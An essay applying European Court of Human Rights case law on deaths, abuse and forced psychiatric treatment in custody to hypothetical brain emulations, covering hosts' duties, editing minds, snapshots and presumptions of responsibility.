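Violence by other prisoners is easier to predict than suicide, partly because violent people often have records. In November 1994 Christopher Edwards was sharing a cell in Chelmsford prison with Richard Linford, a mentally ill man with a history of violence. Linford kicked and stamped him to death. Doctors, police and prosecutors had all known something about Linford but had not passed it on, and the prison had screened him badly on arrival. The Court found a violation in *Edwards v. the United Kingdom* (2002).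 It did not require any single officer to have known everything, since the state as a whole had the information.

In Moldova, a prisoner named Petrov repeatedly told the prison administration and judges that he was a "pariah", according to an English version of the judgment from the European Court of Human Rights, but nobody made him any safer. Petrov, who was serving a sentence for murder, belonged to the lowest caste of an informal hierarchy among inmates that dates from Soviet times. He described having to walk along the walls, eat apart from the others and do up to 14 hours a day of unpaid building work, and he recorded some of this on a phone.

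The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Petrov on 5 March 2026. According to its summary, *Judgment concerning the Republic of Moldova* (2026), the authorities were fully aware of his situation and their inaction amounted to tolerance of it. Petrov did not have to show that anyone had beaten him or threatened his life, because the duty also covers degrading treatment.

### An overdose in a Danish prison

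Staff were much less certain of the danger in *Rasmussen and Others v. Denmark* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case. One evening in November 2017, a prisoner warned staff that J.F., a known drug user, had stolen a bottle of methadone tablets and taken too many. Officers moved J.F. to the medical unit and telephoned a nurse. One of them took him out to smoke and choose library books, partly to see how steady he was. J.F. denied taking anything and declined a doctor. An officer checked on him about once an hour and saw him moving or heard him snoring. At 12.15 a.m. he was neither moving nor snoring. He died of a mixture of methadone, other opioids and sedatives.

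The judges thought it "would certainly have been prudent to call a doctor" but found no violation, because J.F. often looked intoxicated and had seemed no worse than usual that evening. They also restated a second, weaker duty to take basic precautions for everyone in custody, even without any sign of danger. Moving J.F. to the medical unit and checking on him hourly was enough to meet this duty.

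Van Steendam (2026), in *Rasmussen and Others v. Denmark*, asks whether this makes danger normal for addicts, so that the people at greatest risk get the least protection. Emulations made from faulty scans could have the same problem. If an emulation complains of pain every day, its host may dismiss a complaint caused by a new and serious fault.

A host would have to check on an emulation once every subjective hour. At 1,000 times normal speed, that means a check every 3.6 seconds, which only software could do.

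### Intruders and stolen copies

A host always knows that somebody might break into its computers. That risk is too general to trigger the operational duty, but it does call for basic precautions such as encryption, prompt updates and limits on which staff can open an emulation's files. The operational duty would begin with a specific warning, such as a supplier's report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in software the host uses, or log entries showing repeated attempts to reach one emulation. The host can easily identify who is at risk, because it knows which emulations run on which machine.

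If an emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, an intruder could torment it for almost six subjective weeks in one hour of clock time. Waiting for an engineer to drive in would therefore not be a reasonable response, and the system should disconnect or pause the emulation automatically.

Protective measures can themselves become abuse, however. In *Case of Makki v. Denmark* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered a patient whom Danish psychiatric staff had strapped to his bed for 11 days and 11 hours after he assaulted a nurse. The Court accepted that he was dangerous. It still found a violation, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Danish Verdicts*, because nothing sufficiently justified restraining him for so long, including the wait for a place in a more secure unit. By analogy, a host may isolate an emulation completely during an attack,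 but it may not keep the emulation isolated for months just because rebuilding the network is tedious.

Illicit copying fits the test less well because the victim is the copy, who wakes under the thief's control and didn't exist when the host should have acted. The theft needn't hurt the original. A court could still reasonably treat the original as the identified person, since the copy would remember being that person. The host can also no longer help once the file is stolen, so nearly all of its duty has to be met beforehand.

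A host should at least be able to tell that a theft has happened. The Danish prison kept no running count of its methadone, so nobody could say for certain whether a bottle was missing. The judges agreed that a count could have settled the question quickly, though it wouldn't have stopped the theft. A host that doesn't log every reading of an emulation's file would have the same problem, and a theft would be even harder to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place.

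### Failing hardware

Disks fail at fairly steady rates, which makes hardware failure the most foreseeable threat. In a hypothetical case where a host stores 1,000 emulations, each only on its own disk, and each disk has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the host would lose about ten emulations a year. Nobody can predict which ten, so the host could argue that no *identified* person was at risk.

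The duty to take basic precautions answers that argument. If the host keeps a second copy of each emulation on an independent disk and replaces any failed disk within a day, the yearly chance of losing a given emulation is roughly:

2 × 0.01 × (0.01 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.00000055

For 1,000 emulations, that is one loss in about 1,800 years. Losses would be more frequent if a fire or a bad software update could destroy both disks, but no court would call the price of a second disk an impossible burden. When a particular disk starts returning errors, the host also knows whose life is in danger.

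The failure can still cause harm when a backup exists, because restoring last night's copy of a fast emulation could erase years of its life. Hosts should therefore schedule backups by the emulation's subjective time. A host should also remain responsible if the person survives. In *Jeanty v. Belgium* (2020), the Court considered that the right to life applied to a prisoner who had survived his suicide attempts without life-threatening injuries, although it found no violation.

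### Abuse by another emulation

Emulations that share a simulated town could bully, exploit or exclude one another. The host would control who lives there, as a prison controls who shares a cell, and *Edwards* suggests that the host should check a newcomer's history before choosing neighbours. An emulation also needs some way to call for help that other emulations can't block.

*Petrov* shows the risk of letting some detainees control others. Moldovan prisons relied on informal leaders among the prisoners to keep order because they were short of staff. Europe's anti-torture committee, the CPT (2026), has urged Moldova to take privileges away from these leaders, assess each prisoner's risks and needs, house prisoners in smaller units and employ enough trained staff. A host might likewise be tempted to give one trusted emulation extra computing power in exchange for managing a few hundred others.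 If the others then complained about their treatment, the host could hardly claim that it didn't know.

Hosts would have fewer excuses than prisons, since separating two emulations doesn't require another cell. The software could let any emulation make itself invisible and unreachable to another. Blocking others would not help someone whom everybody shuns, as the other prisoners shunned Petrov. The host would have to find that person different company.

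### An emulation that asks to be shut down

An emulation with no access to its own files could not kill itself. It would have to ask the host, so the host would know about the wish and would only have to decide how to respond.

The Court has accepted both a duty to prevent suicide and a right to choose death. In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011) it recognised that someone able to decide freely may choose when and how to die, but held that Switzerland did not have to let a man with bipolar disorder obtain a lethal drug without a prescription. The second holding transfers badly to emulations, because an emulation whose host refuses to help it die might have to go on living for centuries, while a biological person whom the state declines to help will still die one day.

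Agreeing at once would also be wrong, because the emulation may be reacting to loneliness, a fault in its model or some other condition that the host created and could fix. The host should look for such causes first and bring in an independent doctor. It can also offer a pause with an agreed restart date. A paused mind can't recover or reconsider, so the pause is useful only if somebody uses the time to repair the fault or find the emulation company.

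If a clear-headed emulation still wants to die after a substantial period of subjective time, and nobody can remedy the cause, refusing to delete it looks more like captivity than protection. Somebody other than the host should make the final decision, because the host would save money by deleting a poor emulation and lose fees by deleting a rich one.

Old snapshots complicate this. A person restarted from a snapshot made before the despair began might be glad to be alive, which is a reason to keep the snapshot. But the emulation asking to die may dread such a restart, particularly if whatever caused its misery would happen again. A ban on restarting the snapshot without a court's permission might satisfy some emulations, though probably not one that distrusts its host.

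### Why the duty rewards surveillance

In prison cases, judges look at outward signs such as threats and earlier attempts, but a host also has its record of the emulation's brain. As methods of reading that record improve, lawyers for a dead emulation's family could find despair in it, or fear of a neighbour, and argue that the host should have known. The host could be said to have constructive knowledge of almost everything, and its safest policy would be to read every mind all the time, whereas *Farmer* would encourage it never to look.

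Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Voluntary psychiatric patients, suicide and the duty to protect* reports that reviewers of English mental health law worried that the *Rabone* ruling might make psychiatric professionals more risk-averse.

Constant reading would also produce many false alarms. Bartlett (2019), in *The Right to Life and the Scope of Control*, points out that suicide is so rare, and methods of predicting it so poor, that hospitals already detain many people who would never have killed themselves. Even with better methods, most alarms would be false if few emulations were suicidal. If ten of 10,000 emulations were suicidal, software that flagged nine of the ten and 5% of the others would flag about 509 emulations, fewer than 2% of them suicidal. A friendly conversation with each of the 509 might be worthwhile, but pausing or restricting them all would wrong about 500 people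 to protect nine.

Surveillance can be harmful even when nobody acts on what it shows. In February 2026 the European Court ruled on the treatment of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the ill-treatment the court found included constant video surveillance and security checks every hour or two that kept him from sleeping. By contrast, hourly checks counted in Denmark's favour when J.F. might have been dying.

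### Whether privacy limits what a host ought to know

A host's best reply to the grieving family is that it had no right to read the emulation's mind, so it can't be at fault for not knowing what the emulation was thinking. Case law gives this some support. In *Fernandes de Oliveira* the judges approved of checking on patients mainly at meals and medication times, partly because this respected A.J.'s privacy, and noted that he might well have challenged closer surveillance. In *Rasmussen* the judges declined to say that officers should have forced a search or urine test on J.F., since either would have infringed his autonomy.

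The family could answer with *Edwards*, because Britain already had the information about Linford and failed to use it, and a host already has the emulation's brain state. But a doctor had understood Linford's illness and written it down, while nobody can learn anything from a stored brain state without interpreting it, and interpreting it is the intrusion. It seems fairer to hold a host responsible only for what it has lawfully interpreted.

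On its own, that rule would suit a negligent host, which could interpret nothing and claim to be respecting privacy. The law would therefore have to require every host, at a minimum, to monitor its machines, read and answer what emulations tell it, investigate reports from the emulations' friends, and run an alarm that reveals severe distress and nothing else. If a host did all this competently, a court should not blame it for missing what only a deeper search would have found.

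This minimum would deal with most of the threats without anyone reading an emulation's mind. Hosts can use server logs to detect intruders, copying and failing disks, and an emulation can report that it is being bullied or wants to be shut down. An emulation is harder to protect if it hides its despair, or is too frightened of a neighbour to complain, and isn't distressed enough to set off the alarm. Some of these emulations would suffer harm that closer surveillance could have prevented.

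An emulation could reduce that risk by agreeing to closer monitoring. In his dissent, Pinto de Albuquerque similarly suggests that hospitals use video cameras or voluntary electronic tags instead of walls, with the patient's consent for any surveillance of private rooms. The emulation would have to be able to withdraw its consent, and the host couldn't make monitoring a condition of running it.

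## Treatment without consent and the editing of an emulated mind

When an emulation is in severe distress, its host can talk to it, find it company or improve its surroundings. The host could also edit the emulation's mind, and might want to even if the emulation objected. Psychiatric hospitals do something similar when they medicate patients who refuse, so the law on forced treatment is the closest precedent.

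### When a hospital may override a refusal

The basic test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992). Istvan Herczegfalvy served two prison sentences for assault, then stayed in detention because psychiatrists considered him mentally ill and dangerous. In 1979 he went on hunger strike, partly because the authorities would not give him his files. A psychiatric hospital force-fed him, sedated him against his will and strapped him to a bed. He lost teeth and had ribs broken while resisting the drugs. Early in 1980 he spent about two weeks in handcuffs with a belt around his ankles.

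The Court held that doctors may use force to preserve the health of patients who are "entirely incapable of deciding for themselves". Therapeutically necessary treatment is not, as a rule, inhuman or degrading, but judges must be satisfied that the necessity has been "convincingly shown".

Herczegfalvy lost on this point. The judges found the length of the restraint worrying, but said the evidence did not disprove Austria's claim that psychiatrists of the time would have thought it necessary. This is a strange way to apply the test, because a patient's failure to disprove the claim doesn't show that the restraint was necessary. Austria did lose on other points, because its courts had reviewed the detention too rarely and the hospital had sent most of Herczegfalvy's letters to his legal guardian, who chose which to pass on.

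The Court was much stricter in *Spivak v. Ukraine* (2025). Gennadiy Spivak had attempted to kill an acquaintance while drunk and in a brief state of disturbed consciousness. Forensic psychiatrists found that he had no mental illness, but a court sent him to a high-security psychiatric hospital in case the disturbance recurred. Staff there gave him neuroleptics, drugs normally used for psychosis, every day for almost two years. They did not diagnose a disorder until three months after he arrived. When he questioned the treatment, they usually continued it or raised the dose.

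Because the hospital had total control over Spivak, the judges expected the authorities to justify giving him the drugs, but the authorities could not. The Court concluded that the staff were retaliating against him and trying to control his behaviour, and awarded him €25,000. A host that edited an emulation after it complained would raise the same suspicion, so the host should have to prove that the edit was treatment.

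### Somebody other than the doctor

A doctor can be sincere and still be wrong. In *X v. Finland* (2012), the patient was a retired paediatrician who continued in private practice. Prosecutors accused her of helping a mother hide her daughter, whom the mother believed the father had abused. A psychiatrist diagnosed a delusional disorder, and the authorities committed her to hospital in February 2005. She refused tablets, so staff injected her with one antipsychotic at first and then with another every two weeks.

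She said staff told her the drugs would cure her delusion that her telephone was under surveillance. During the investigation, police had in fact obtained call records showing calls to and from a phone in her possession. The Court did not decide whether she was deluded or needed the drugs. It found a violation because Finnish law treated the order confining her as permission to medicate her, left every decision to her doctors, and gave her no way to ask a court to stop them.

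Finland took nearly twelve years to change this. Patients have been able to appeal against forced medication only since April 2024, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *H.H. v. Finland* (2025). The Council of Europe stopped supervising the earlier case a few weeks before the change took effect. H.H., another patient, had asked an administrative court three times in 2020 to hear her in person. The court refused each time, twice citing a hearing it had held in 2018, and the European Court found a violation.

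Permission to run an emulation should never include permission to alter it. An independent reviewer should approve any edit that the emulation has not agreed to, and should speak to the emulation shortly before deciding. An old hearing would be even weaker evidence about an emulation than about a patient, because the host might have edited the emulation since the hearing.

### A duty to offer treatment

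René Rooman complained that nobody treated him. He belonged to Belgium's German-speaking minority and had been convicted of sexual offences against children. In 2004 the state moved him to a secure psychiatric institution in French-speaking Belgium. A psychiatrist advised several years of therapy in German, the only language he spoke, but the institution had no German-speaking therapist. An outside psychologist saw him for about six months in 2010, until the state failed to pay the fees.

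In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the Grand Chamber found that holding a German-speaking detainee for about thirteen years without psychiatric care in his language was degrading treatment. It found no such violation after August 2017, when Belgium began offering him a German-speaking psychologist and psychiatrist. Detainees have no general right to treatment in their own language, but here the language barrier was the only thing keeping him from treatment. The judges added that he was entitled to refuse what Belgium offered, although refusing might delay his release.

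A host that keeps an emulation from moving elsewhere because it is ill should likewise have to offer it real treatment, which the emulation could refuse. For a fast emulation, treatment includes slowing it down for sessions with a human therapist.

### Changing parameters and dulling distress

Suppose an emulation becomes paranoid and its host wants to weaken the emulation's dopamine signals, roughly as an antipsychotic drug would. A drug spreads through the body and wears off, whereas the host can set the strength of the signals to an exact value. But the host may not know what the change will do to the person.

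Herczegfalvy and X could feel the needle, and X could show an outside doctor her bruise. An emulation might notice only that it felt calmer, or that an old grievance no longer seemed important, and would have no reason to suspect an edit. The host should therefore have to tell the emulation about every change to its mind, and keep a log that the host cannot alter and an outsider can read.

A host would find it harder than a hospital to show that intervening without consent was necessary. Austria could argue that Herczegfalvy would have died while his doctors waited for a judge. An emulation cannot starve, and its host can pause it until a reviewer arrives, so very few emergencies would justify editing it before the review. The pause would itself be an intervention without consent, and the host should end it as soon as the reviewer is ready to hear the emulation.

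Hosts would probably be most tempted to edit an emulation to dull its distress. This would be kind to an emulation in constant pain because its model is faulty, and most such emulations would presumably ask for it. But distress is often a reasonable response to an emulation's circumstances. If an emulation is miserable because it has spoken to nobody for a subjective year, reducing its capacity for loneliness would relieve the misery without ending the isolation that caused it.

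According to *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, Inimõiguste giid's Estonian guide to the Court's decisions, physical restraints may be used only to prevent imminent harm, and restlessness alone does not justify strapping a patient to a bed for long periods. By analogy, a host should not sedate an emulation for being angry or tiresome. The host should first look for a cause it could fix, as it should when an emulation asks to be shut down.

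### Restoring an earlier snapshot

A host could also treat a breakdown by restarting the emulation from an earlier snapshot. If the breakdown began ten minutes ago, the emulation would lose little.

Suppose an emulation breaks down after learning that its daughter has died, and its host restores a snapshot from the previous week. The restored emulation is well, but thinks its daughter is alive. It may break down again if the host tells it the truth. Otherwise, the host has to keep deceiving it, perhaps by screening its messages and visitors. Restoring the snapshot has also erased a week of the emulation's life and any evidence of what the host did in that time.

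Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that runs an emulation named Emma. She starts as a composite of thousands of scanned brains, so she isn't a copy of any one person. To make her safe and useful, the company erases her memory and adjusts her parameters whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and routinely uses saved snapshots to return her to her most productive states. For office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

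The philosophers list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, stunting her abilities and destroying many of her copies. They argue that each wrong would be easy to commit, but they don't predict that companies will behave like this or claim that nobody could make an emulation safe by ethical means.

A host treating a sick emulation has a partial defence, because Bradley and Saad accept that causing suffering need not be wrong when it prevents greater harm, as in much of medicine. Much of the case against Emma's company, by contrast, is that it harms her for other people's benefit. But a host that sells an emulation's work also gains from making the emulation cheerful and obedient, so reviewers should be most suspicious of edits that would make the emulation more profitable.

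If a host restores an earlier snapshot, it should first save the emulation's current state so that somebody can return to it once a better treatment exists. This preserves the later memories but leaves two versions with a claim to the same life. The person in the saved state might wake years later to find that the restored version has remarried.

### Trying repairs on copies

A host could also copy a sick emulation ten times, try a different repair on each copy and keep the best result. If each repair has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is:

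1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Ten attempts offer far better odds of a successful repair than one, and a surgeon who could do the same would be tempted to. But on average eight of the ten repairs would fail, each on a conscious person.

Bradley and Saad argue that a pleasant life does not generally cancel out a wrong, and that compensation certainly can't pass from one person to another. A thief who steals from you doesn't repair the theft by giving a stranger a generous gift. In the same way, the cured copy's good health would not make up for what the other copies went through. A copy in agony would get little comfort if the host replied that all ten are the same person and that this person got better.

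If the host tries the repairs one after another, restoring the original state after each failure, it can stop at the first success. With a limit of ten attempts, it would make about 4.5 on average, of which about 3.6 would fail, compared with eight failures if it made all ten. Each failed attempt still creates an experience and then discards it. The host should therefore try repairs in sequence, starting with the one most likely to work, and test whatever it can on parts of the model too small to feel anything.

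The emulation could agree to all this while it was well. Every copy would remember agreeing, although one whose repair failed might regret it. The host should store failed copies rather than delete them, and should not restart one just to try another idea.

### Consent that an edit can produce

After several months of injections, X stopped struggling, and over Christmas she gave herself one with a nurse's help. The Finnish government told the Court that her attitude had become "more accommodating". The change might mean that the drugs were working and she could see it, but she might also have been worn down, since she still objected aloud.

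Spivak's signature was no more reliable. He signed typed forms saying he didn't want to attend his hearings, and the Court accepted evidence that the hospital pressed patients to sign them. He also said on leaving that he had no complaints, but later explained that he had feared the hospital would never release him.

A host could edit an emulation to be sincerely grateful for the edit, without applying any pressure. Bradley and Saad make this point about surveillance. In their example, Emma might agree to constant monitoring once the company had shaped her mind, but her consent doesn't excuse the monitoring if it depends on earlier deception and brainwashing.

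What an emulation says after treatment should carry some weight. People who recover from psychosis are sometimes truly glad that somebody treated them, and an emulation might be too. But its approval can't count as consent, which it must give before the edit and after hearing what the host intends to change. The host should also keep a snapshot from just before the edit, so that a reviewer can compare the two states and check whether the host changed only what it had described.

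A host may want to reverse an earlier edit that the emulation now likes. If the host made the edit without permission, reversing it against the emulation's will would be a second forced edit, and the emulation might have built years of friendships and plans on its altered character. The unedited snapshot would show who the emulation used to be, but it could not settle the matter, because the person living now also has a claim to remain as they are.

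### Whether coercive psychiatry is the wrong model

The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the assumption behind all these safeguards, that treating somebody against their will is sometimes right. It holds that states may not detain people because of an impairment, even where the law allows this only if they are also dangerous, and that doctors may not treat anyone without that person's own consent. Where nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not on a judgement about their best interests.

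Juan Méndez, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, took a similar position in a 2013 report that the Court quotes in *Spivak*. He called for "an absolute ban on all forced and non-consensual medical interventions" on people with disabilities, including neuroleptic drugs. He also wrote that governments often wrongly defend forced treatment by appealing to therapeutic necessity, the test from *Herczegfalvy*.

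In General Comment 35 (2014), the UN Human Rights Committee says that a disability cannot in itself justify detention, but it allows detention as a last resort to protect the person from serious harm or to prevent injury to others. The European Court of Human Rights also allows detention and forced treatment under certain conditions. In *Spivak*, it acknowledged that compulsory treatment seems to conflict with personal autonomy, but it kept the necessity test and asked for stronger safeguards. The Council of Europe spent years drafting a protocol on involuntary placement and treatment, despite strong opposition from disability organisations. Its governments suspended the draft's adoption in 2022.

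The critics' best argument is that psychiatric patients are treated unequally. An adult with cancer may refuse an operation that would save her life, even for foolish reasons, while a psychiatric patient's refusal may be treated as a symptom. Spivak's doctors took his insistence that he was healthy as a sign of illness. Safeguards can also fail for a long time. Ukrainian law required a court to review each patient every six months, but an official report found that the local court had reviewed 45 cases from Spivak's hospital in one day without any of the patients present.

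Defenders of forced treatment reply that the illness causes some refusals. Someone who won't eat because a voice says the food is poisoned is hardly exercising autonomy, and letting them starve seems a poor way to respect them.

For emulations, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. Forced edits would be more powerful than drugs and harder to detect. The strongest reason for forcing treatment on biological patients is that they may die before they can be persuaded, and this mostly doesn't apply to an emulation that its host can pause.

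Some repairs, however, hardly resemble psychiatry. If a memory fault changes a number in an emulation's model and the host restores it from a backup a second later, the host is maintaining its equipment, not judging how anybody ought to think. But if the host discovers the fault ten years later, the emulation may have come to regard the result as part of its personality, and the host should ask before correcting it.

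### What a host could borrow from the critics

A law that banned forced edits could still keep much of what the courts require. Hosts would have to offer treatment, as Belgium had to for Rooman, and they would have to keep honest records and let emulations complain to an outsider in private. Following the critics' approach, hosts could also ask emulations, while they are well, what they would want in a breakdown. One might agree to be restored from a snapshot up to a month old but refuse any change to its personality, and another might prefer to be paused until the host could consult its sister. The host should ask each emulation to renew its instructions at regular intervals of subjective time, since a fast emulation might outgrow them within a few weeks of clock time.

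An emulation could also choose a supporter, such as a friend or another emulation, to explain the options during a crisis and help it express a decision. The supporter should not depend on the host for money or running time.

The most difficult case is an emulation that left no instructions and is now too confused to express any wish. Its host could run a snapshot from before the breakdown and ask the snapshot what it would want. The answer would probably be better evidence than any relative could give, but the running snapshot would be a conscious person with the same memories and attachment to life. After answering, it might reasonably ask the host not to switch it off again.

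## How courts presume a custodian responsible for injury or death

The duties described so far are hard to enforce because the custodian usually holds the evidence of whether it met them. When a prisoner dies in a cell, his family has to rely on records and statements from the people it suspects. An emulation's family would be worse off, because the host would control the only witness. Courts have dealt with this problem for prisoners by presuming the custodian responsible for an injury or death unless it can explain what happened.

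### A taxi driver in Adana

Agit Salman, a taxi driver in the Turkish city of Adana, was 45 and had no history of illness. At about 1 a.m. on 28 April 1992, anti-terrorism police arrested him at a taxi rank during an operation against the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. About a day later, officers brought him to a hospital, where a doctor concluded that he had been dead for 15 to 20 minutes.

The officers said that nobody had questioned him and that he had complained of heart trouble in his cell. The autopsy found an enlarged heart, a broken breastbone, a 5 by 10 centimetre bruise on the chest and grazes on the left ankle. A forensic institute in Istanbul concluded that the stress of the arrest could have stopped his already diseased heart. The prosecutor decided not to charge anyone. A higher court overturned that decision, but the trial court acquitted all ten officers in December 1994 for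 lack of evidence.

Salman's widow had meanwhile complained to Strasbourg. Her case led to the European Court of Human Rights' *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), in which the judges reasoned as follows:

1. Salman entered custody in apparent good health, with no injuries and no active illness.
2. He died in custody, and his body had injuries that he had not had before.
3. Only the authorities knew what had happened in between.
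4. Strong presumptions of fact therefore arose against Turkey, which had to provide "a satisfactory and convincing explanation".
5. Turkey's explanation failed, so Turkey was responsible for his death.

Turkey said that officers had broken Salman's breastbone while trying to revive him on the way to hospital. None of them had mentioned this until July 1996, four years after he died. Turkey also said that the bruise was older than the arrest, and that Salman had struggled for breath before his heart stopped.

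Two foreign pathologists disagreed. When a heart fails slowly, the lungs fill with fluid and commonly weigh 500 to 600 grams, but Salman's weighed 300 grams each, which suggested a quick death. The bruise lay directly over the fracture, so a single blow had probably caused both. The family's photographs also showed bruising on the sole of the left foot, a typical sign of falaka, torture by beating the soles of the feet.

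This evidence was not conclusive, as one of the pathologists conceded that nobody could completely rule out two separate chest injuries. Salman's widow might have lost because of that doubt if she had carried the whole burden of proof, but the burden lay on Turkey, so the doubt counted against the state. The judges then found that the unexplained injuries amounted to torture.

Turkey was held responsible for Salman's death even though everyone agreed that he had heart disease. The disease might explain why a blow killed him, but not who broke his breastbone. A custodian must account for a detainee's injuries as well as offer a plausible cause of death.

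The officers' acquittal was no defence for the state either, because a state can be responsible for a death in custody even if nobody can show which of its officers caused it.

### What the family has to show first

The family must still prove part of the case. Mačkić (2017), in *Proving discriminatory violence at the European Court of Human Rights*, explains that the person complaining must first make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer, by showing that the authorities held the victim and that the harm happened during that time. The burden then passes to the state.

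Even this first stage can be difficult if the state denies having held the victim. In *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), a man living in Germany said that Macedonian agents had detained him and handed him to the CIA, which took him to Afghanistan, but Macedonia denied everything. According to Mačkić, the judges pieced his account together from flight logs, tests on his hair that suggested a long period without food, and geological records of small earthquakes that he remembered from his cell. A former Macedonian interior minister also confirmed in writing that the country had taken part.

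The burden of proof can also shift to a state because it withholds documents. *Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005) concerned people found dead in an area that the army controlled during an operation. Turkey failed to hand over crucial documents, so the Court required it either to show that the documents were irrelevant or to explain the deaths.

The Court has not always been this strict. In *Sevtap Veznedaroğlu v. Turkey*, decided eleven weeks before *Salman*, a woman produced three medical reports of injuries from her time in police custody. Turkey did not deny that she had been injured there, but called the injuries minor. The judges said they could not establish whether the police had caused them, and did not find torture. Judge Bonello objected that the lack of evidence was Turkey's fault and that the Court had made her suffer for it. He seems to have been right, because under the reasoning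 in *Salman*, Turkey should have lost unless it could explain how she was hurt.

### From a Corsican suspect to a single slap

The earliest judgment Mačkić cites for this rule is *Tomasi v. France* (1992). French police held Félix Tomasi, a Corsican shopkeeper, for about two days in 1983 on suspicion of involvement in a deadly attack on a Foreign Legion rest centre. He said officers had slapped, punched and kicked him. Several doctors recorded bruises and grazes soon afterwards.

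France admitted that it couldn't explain the injuries but denied that the police had caused them. The Court noted that nobody had suggested the marks were older than his arrest or that he had inflicted them himself or got them while trying to escape. That left the police as the obvious explanation, and the Court found a violation.

*Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) shows how little harm the rule now requires. Two brothers each said that an officer at the same Brussels police station had slapped him once in the face, about eleven weeks apart. The officers denied it. Each brother had obtained a medical certificate on the day of the alleged slap, and nobody claimed that either had a mark on his face when he entered the station. The Grand Chamber held by fourteen votes to three that Belgium had subjected them to degrading treatment.

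The Court held that the presumption applied because both brothers were under police control, even though neither was in a cell. One was at the police station for an identity check and the other for an interview. The timing of the medical examination matters a great deal after such a short visit, because if the brothers had waited a week to see a doctor, Belgium could have said that somebody else had hit them.

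### How a presumption can prove something beyond reasonable doubt

The European Court says it finds a violation only if the evidence proves one beyond reasonable doubt. This is the standard for criminal convictions in England and the United States, where the prosecution has to meet it and the accused need not explain anything. It seems odd to combine this standard with a rule that requires the state to explain itself.

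The Court's solution dates from *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), which held that proof beyond reasonable doubt can come from several strong inferences that point the same way, or from unrebutted presumptions. The state's failure to explain an injury therefore becomes part of the proof.

To illustrate how strong that proof might be, suppose that 100 people leave police stations with injuries, and that the police caused half of the injuries. Suppose also that innocent officers can give a convincing explanation nine times out of ten, and guilty officers one time out of ten.

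| | Police caused the injury | Police did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 5 | 45 |
| No convincing explanation | 45 | 5 |

The police are to blame in 45 of the 50 unexplained cases. That is strong evidence, but a criminal court would probably not convict somebody with a one in ten chance of being innocent.

The presumption must therefore rest partly on fairness. The police, unlike a detainee's family, can examine detainees when they arrive and record what happens to them. In Adana the police kept no record of when detainees left their cells for questioning, and nothing accounted for the hour and a half between Salman's arrest and his entry in the custody register. It seems fair that missing evidence should count against whoever could have kept it.

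The consequences also differ from those of a criminal trial. Turkey had to compensate Salman's family, including more than £39,000 for lost earnings, but the ruling sent nobody to prison. Even so, Mačkić notes reasons for caution: such a finding stigmatises a state, a government may stay silent because its records are poor and not because it is guilty, and some prisoners exaggerate.

### Scholars' complaints about the standard

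Several scholars doubt that the Court applies the standard it names, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bicknell's *Uncertain Certainty?* describes the dispute. Erdal argued in 2001 that the Court had abandoned this standard in practice, since it was willing to presume a death that nobody had confirmed. Keller and Heri, writing about people who disappear after arrest, call the Court's approach a departure from the standard. Others think the Court uses several standards but has named only one.

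The disappearance cases give the critics some support. In *Kurt v. Turkey* (1998), the Court refused to find that the state had killed or tortured a missing man, because his mother could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A year later, in *Çakıcı v. Turkey*, it found that another missing man had died in custody. The Court had more evidence this time, including a cellmate's account of the man's torture and the authorities' claim that they had found his identity card on a dead militant. But in *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000), the Court again held Turkey responsible for a death, on evidence that Bicknell considers no stronger than in *Kurt*. The dissenting judge thought the case indistinguishable from *Kurt*.

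Bicknell nevertheless defends the Court. She argues that its own version of the standard tolerates some doubt because states often withhold evidence, but that the Court still reaches a high degree of certainty before it finds a violation. An early definition supports her. In a 1969 case against Greece, the European Commission of Human Rights described a reasonable doubt as one that somebody can justify with reasons drawn from the facts, not one that exists only in theory.

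A weakness of this defence is that if the Court alone decides what "beyond reasonable doubt" means, a grieving family can learn very little from the phrase about how much evidence it needs. Bicknell herself criticises the Court for being inconsistent about its own procedural rules. One of them, Rule 44C, allows the judges to draw inferences when a party withholds information, but does not mention reversing the burden of proof. By her count, the Court reversed the burden in 27 cases in 2016 without citing the rule once. She suggests rewriting the rule to describe what the judges do, and citing it every time.

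A legislature that adopted the presumption for emulations could avoid much of this confusion by leaving out the criminal phrase and stating what the family must show, what the host must then explain, and how convincing the explanation must be.

### The duty to investigate

In *Salman* the Court found a second violation of the right to life because Turkey had not investigated the death effectively. The duty to investigate arose as soon as the authorities learned that a man had died in custody, even without a complaint from the family or evidence that an officer was to blame.

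The autopsy was the main problem. The doctor judged the age of the chest bruise by its colour, when a simple tissue test could have shown whether it was fresh. He took no proper photographs and did not dissect the foot, the ankle or the back. He wrote that resuscitation could have caused the broken breastbone, but never checked whether anyone had attempted it. The Istanbul institute relied on his findings, and the prosecutor and the trial court relied on the institute's conclusions.

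This poor autopsy protected the officers in Turkey, but it hurt the government's case at the European Court of Human Rights, where Turkey had the burden of explaining the injuries and no reliable medical evidence to support its explanation. The judges did not regard one of Turkey's experts as independent because she had also signed the institute's report.

The UN Human Rights Committee ties the presumption more closely to the investigation. Under paragraph 29 of its General Comment 36 (2018), a death in custody in unnatural circumstances creates a presumption that the state arbitrarily took a life. The state can rebut this presumption only through a proper investigation showing that it met its obligations, so a government that does not investigate can't rebut it by offering a plausible explanation later.

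However, limiting the presumption to "unnatural" deaths means a custodian could try to avoid it by calling every death natural. Turkey said that Salman had died naturally, and only an investigation could show whether this was true. The European rule is better on this point because the death itself triggers the duty to investigate.

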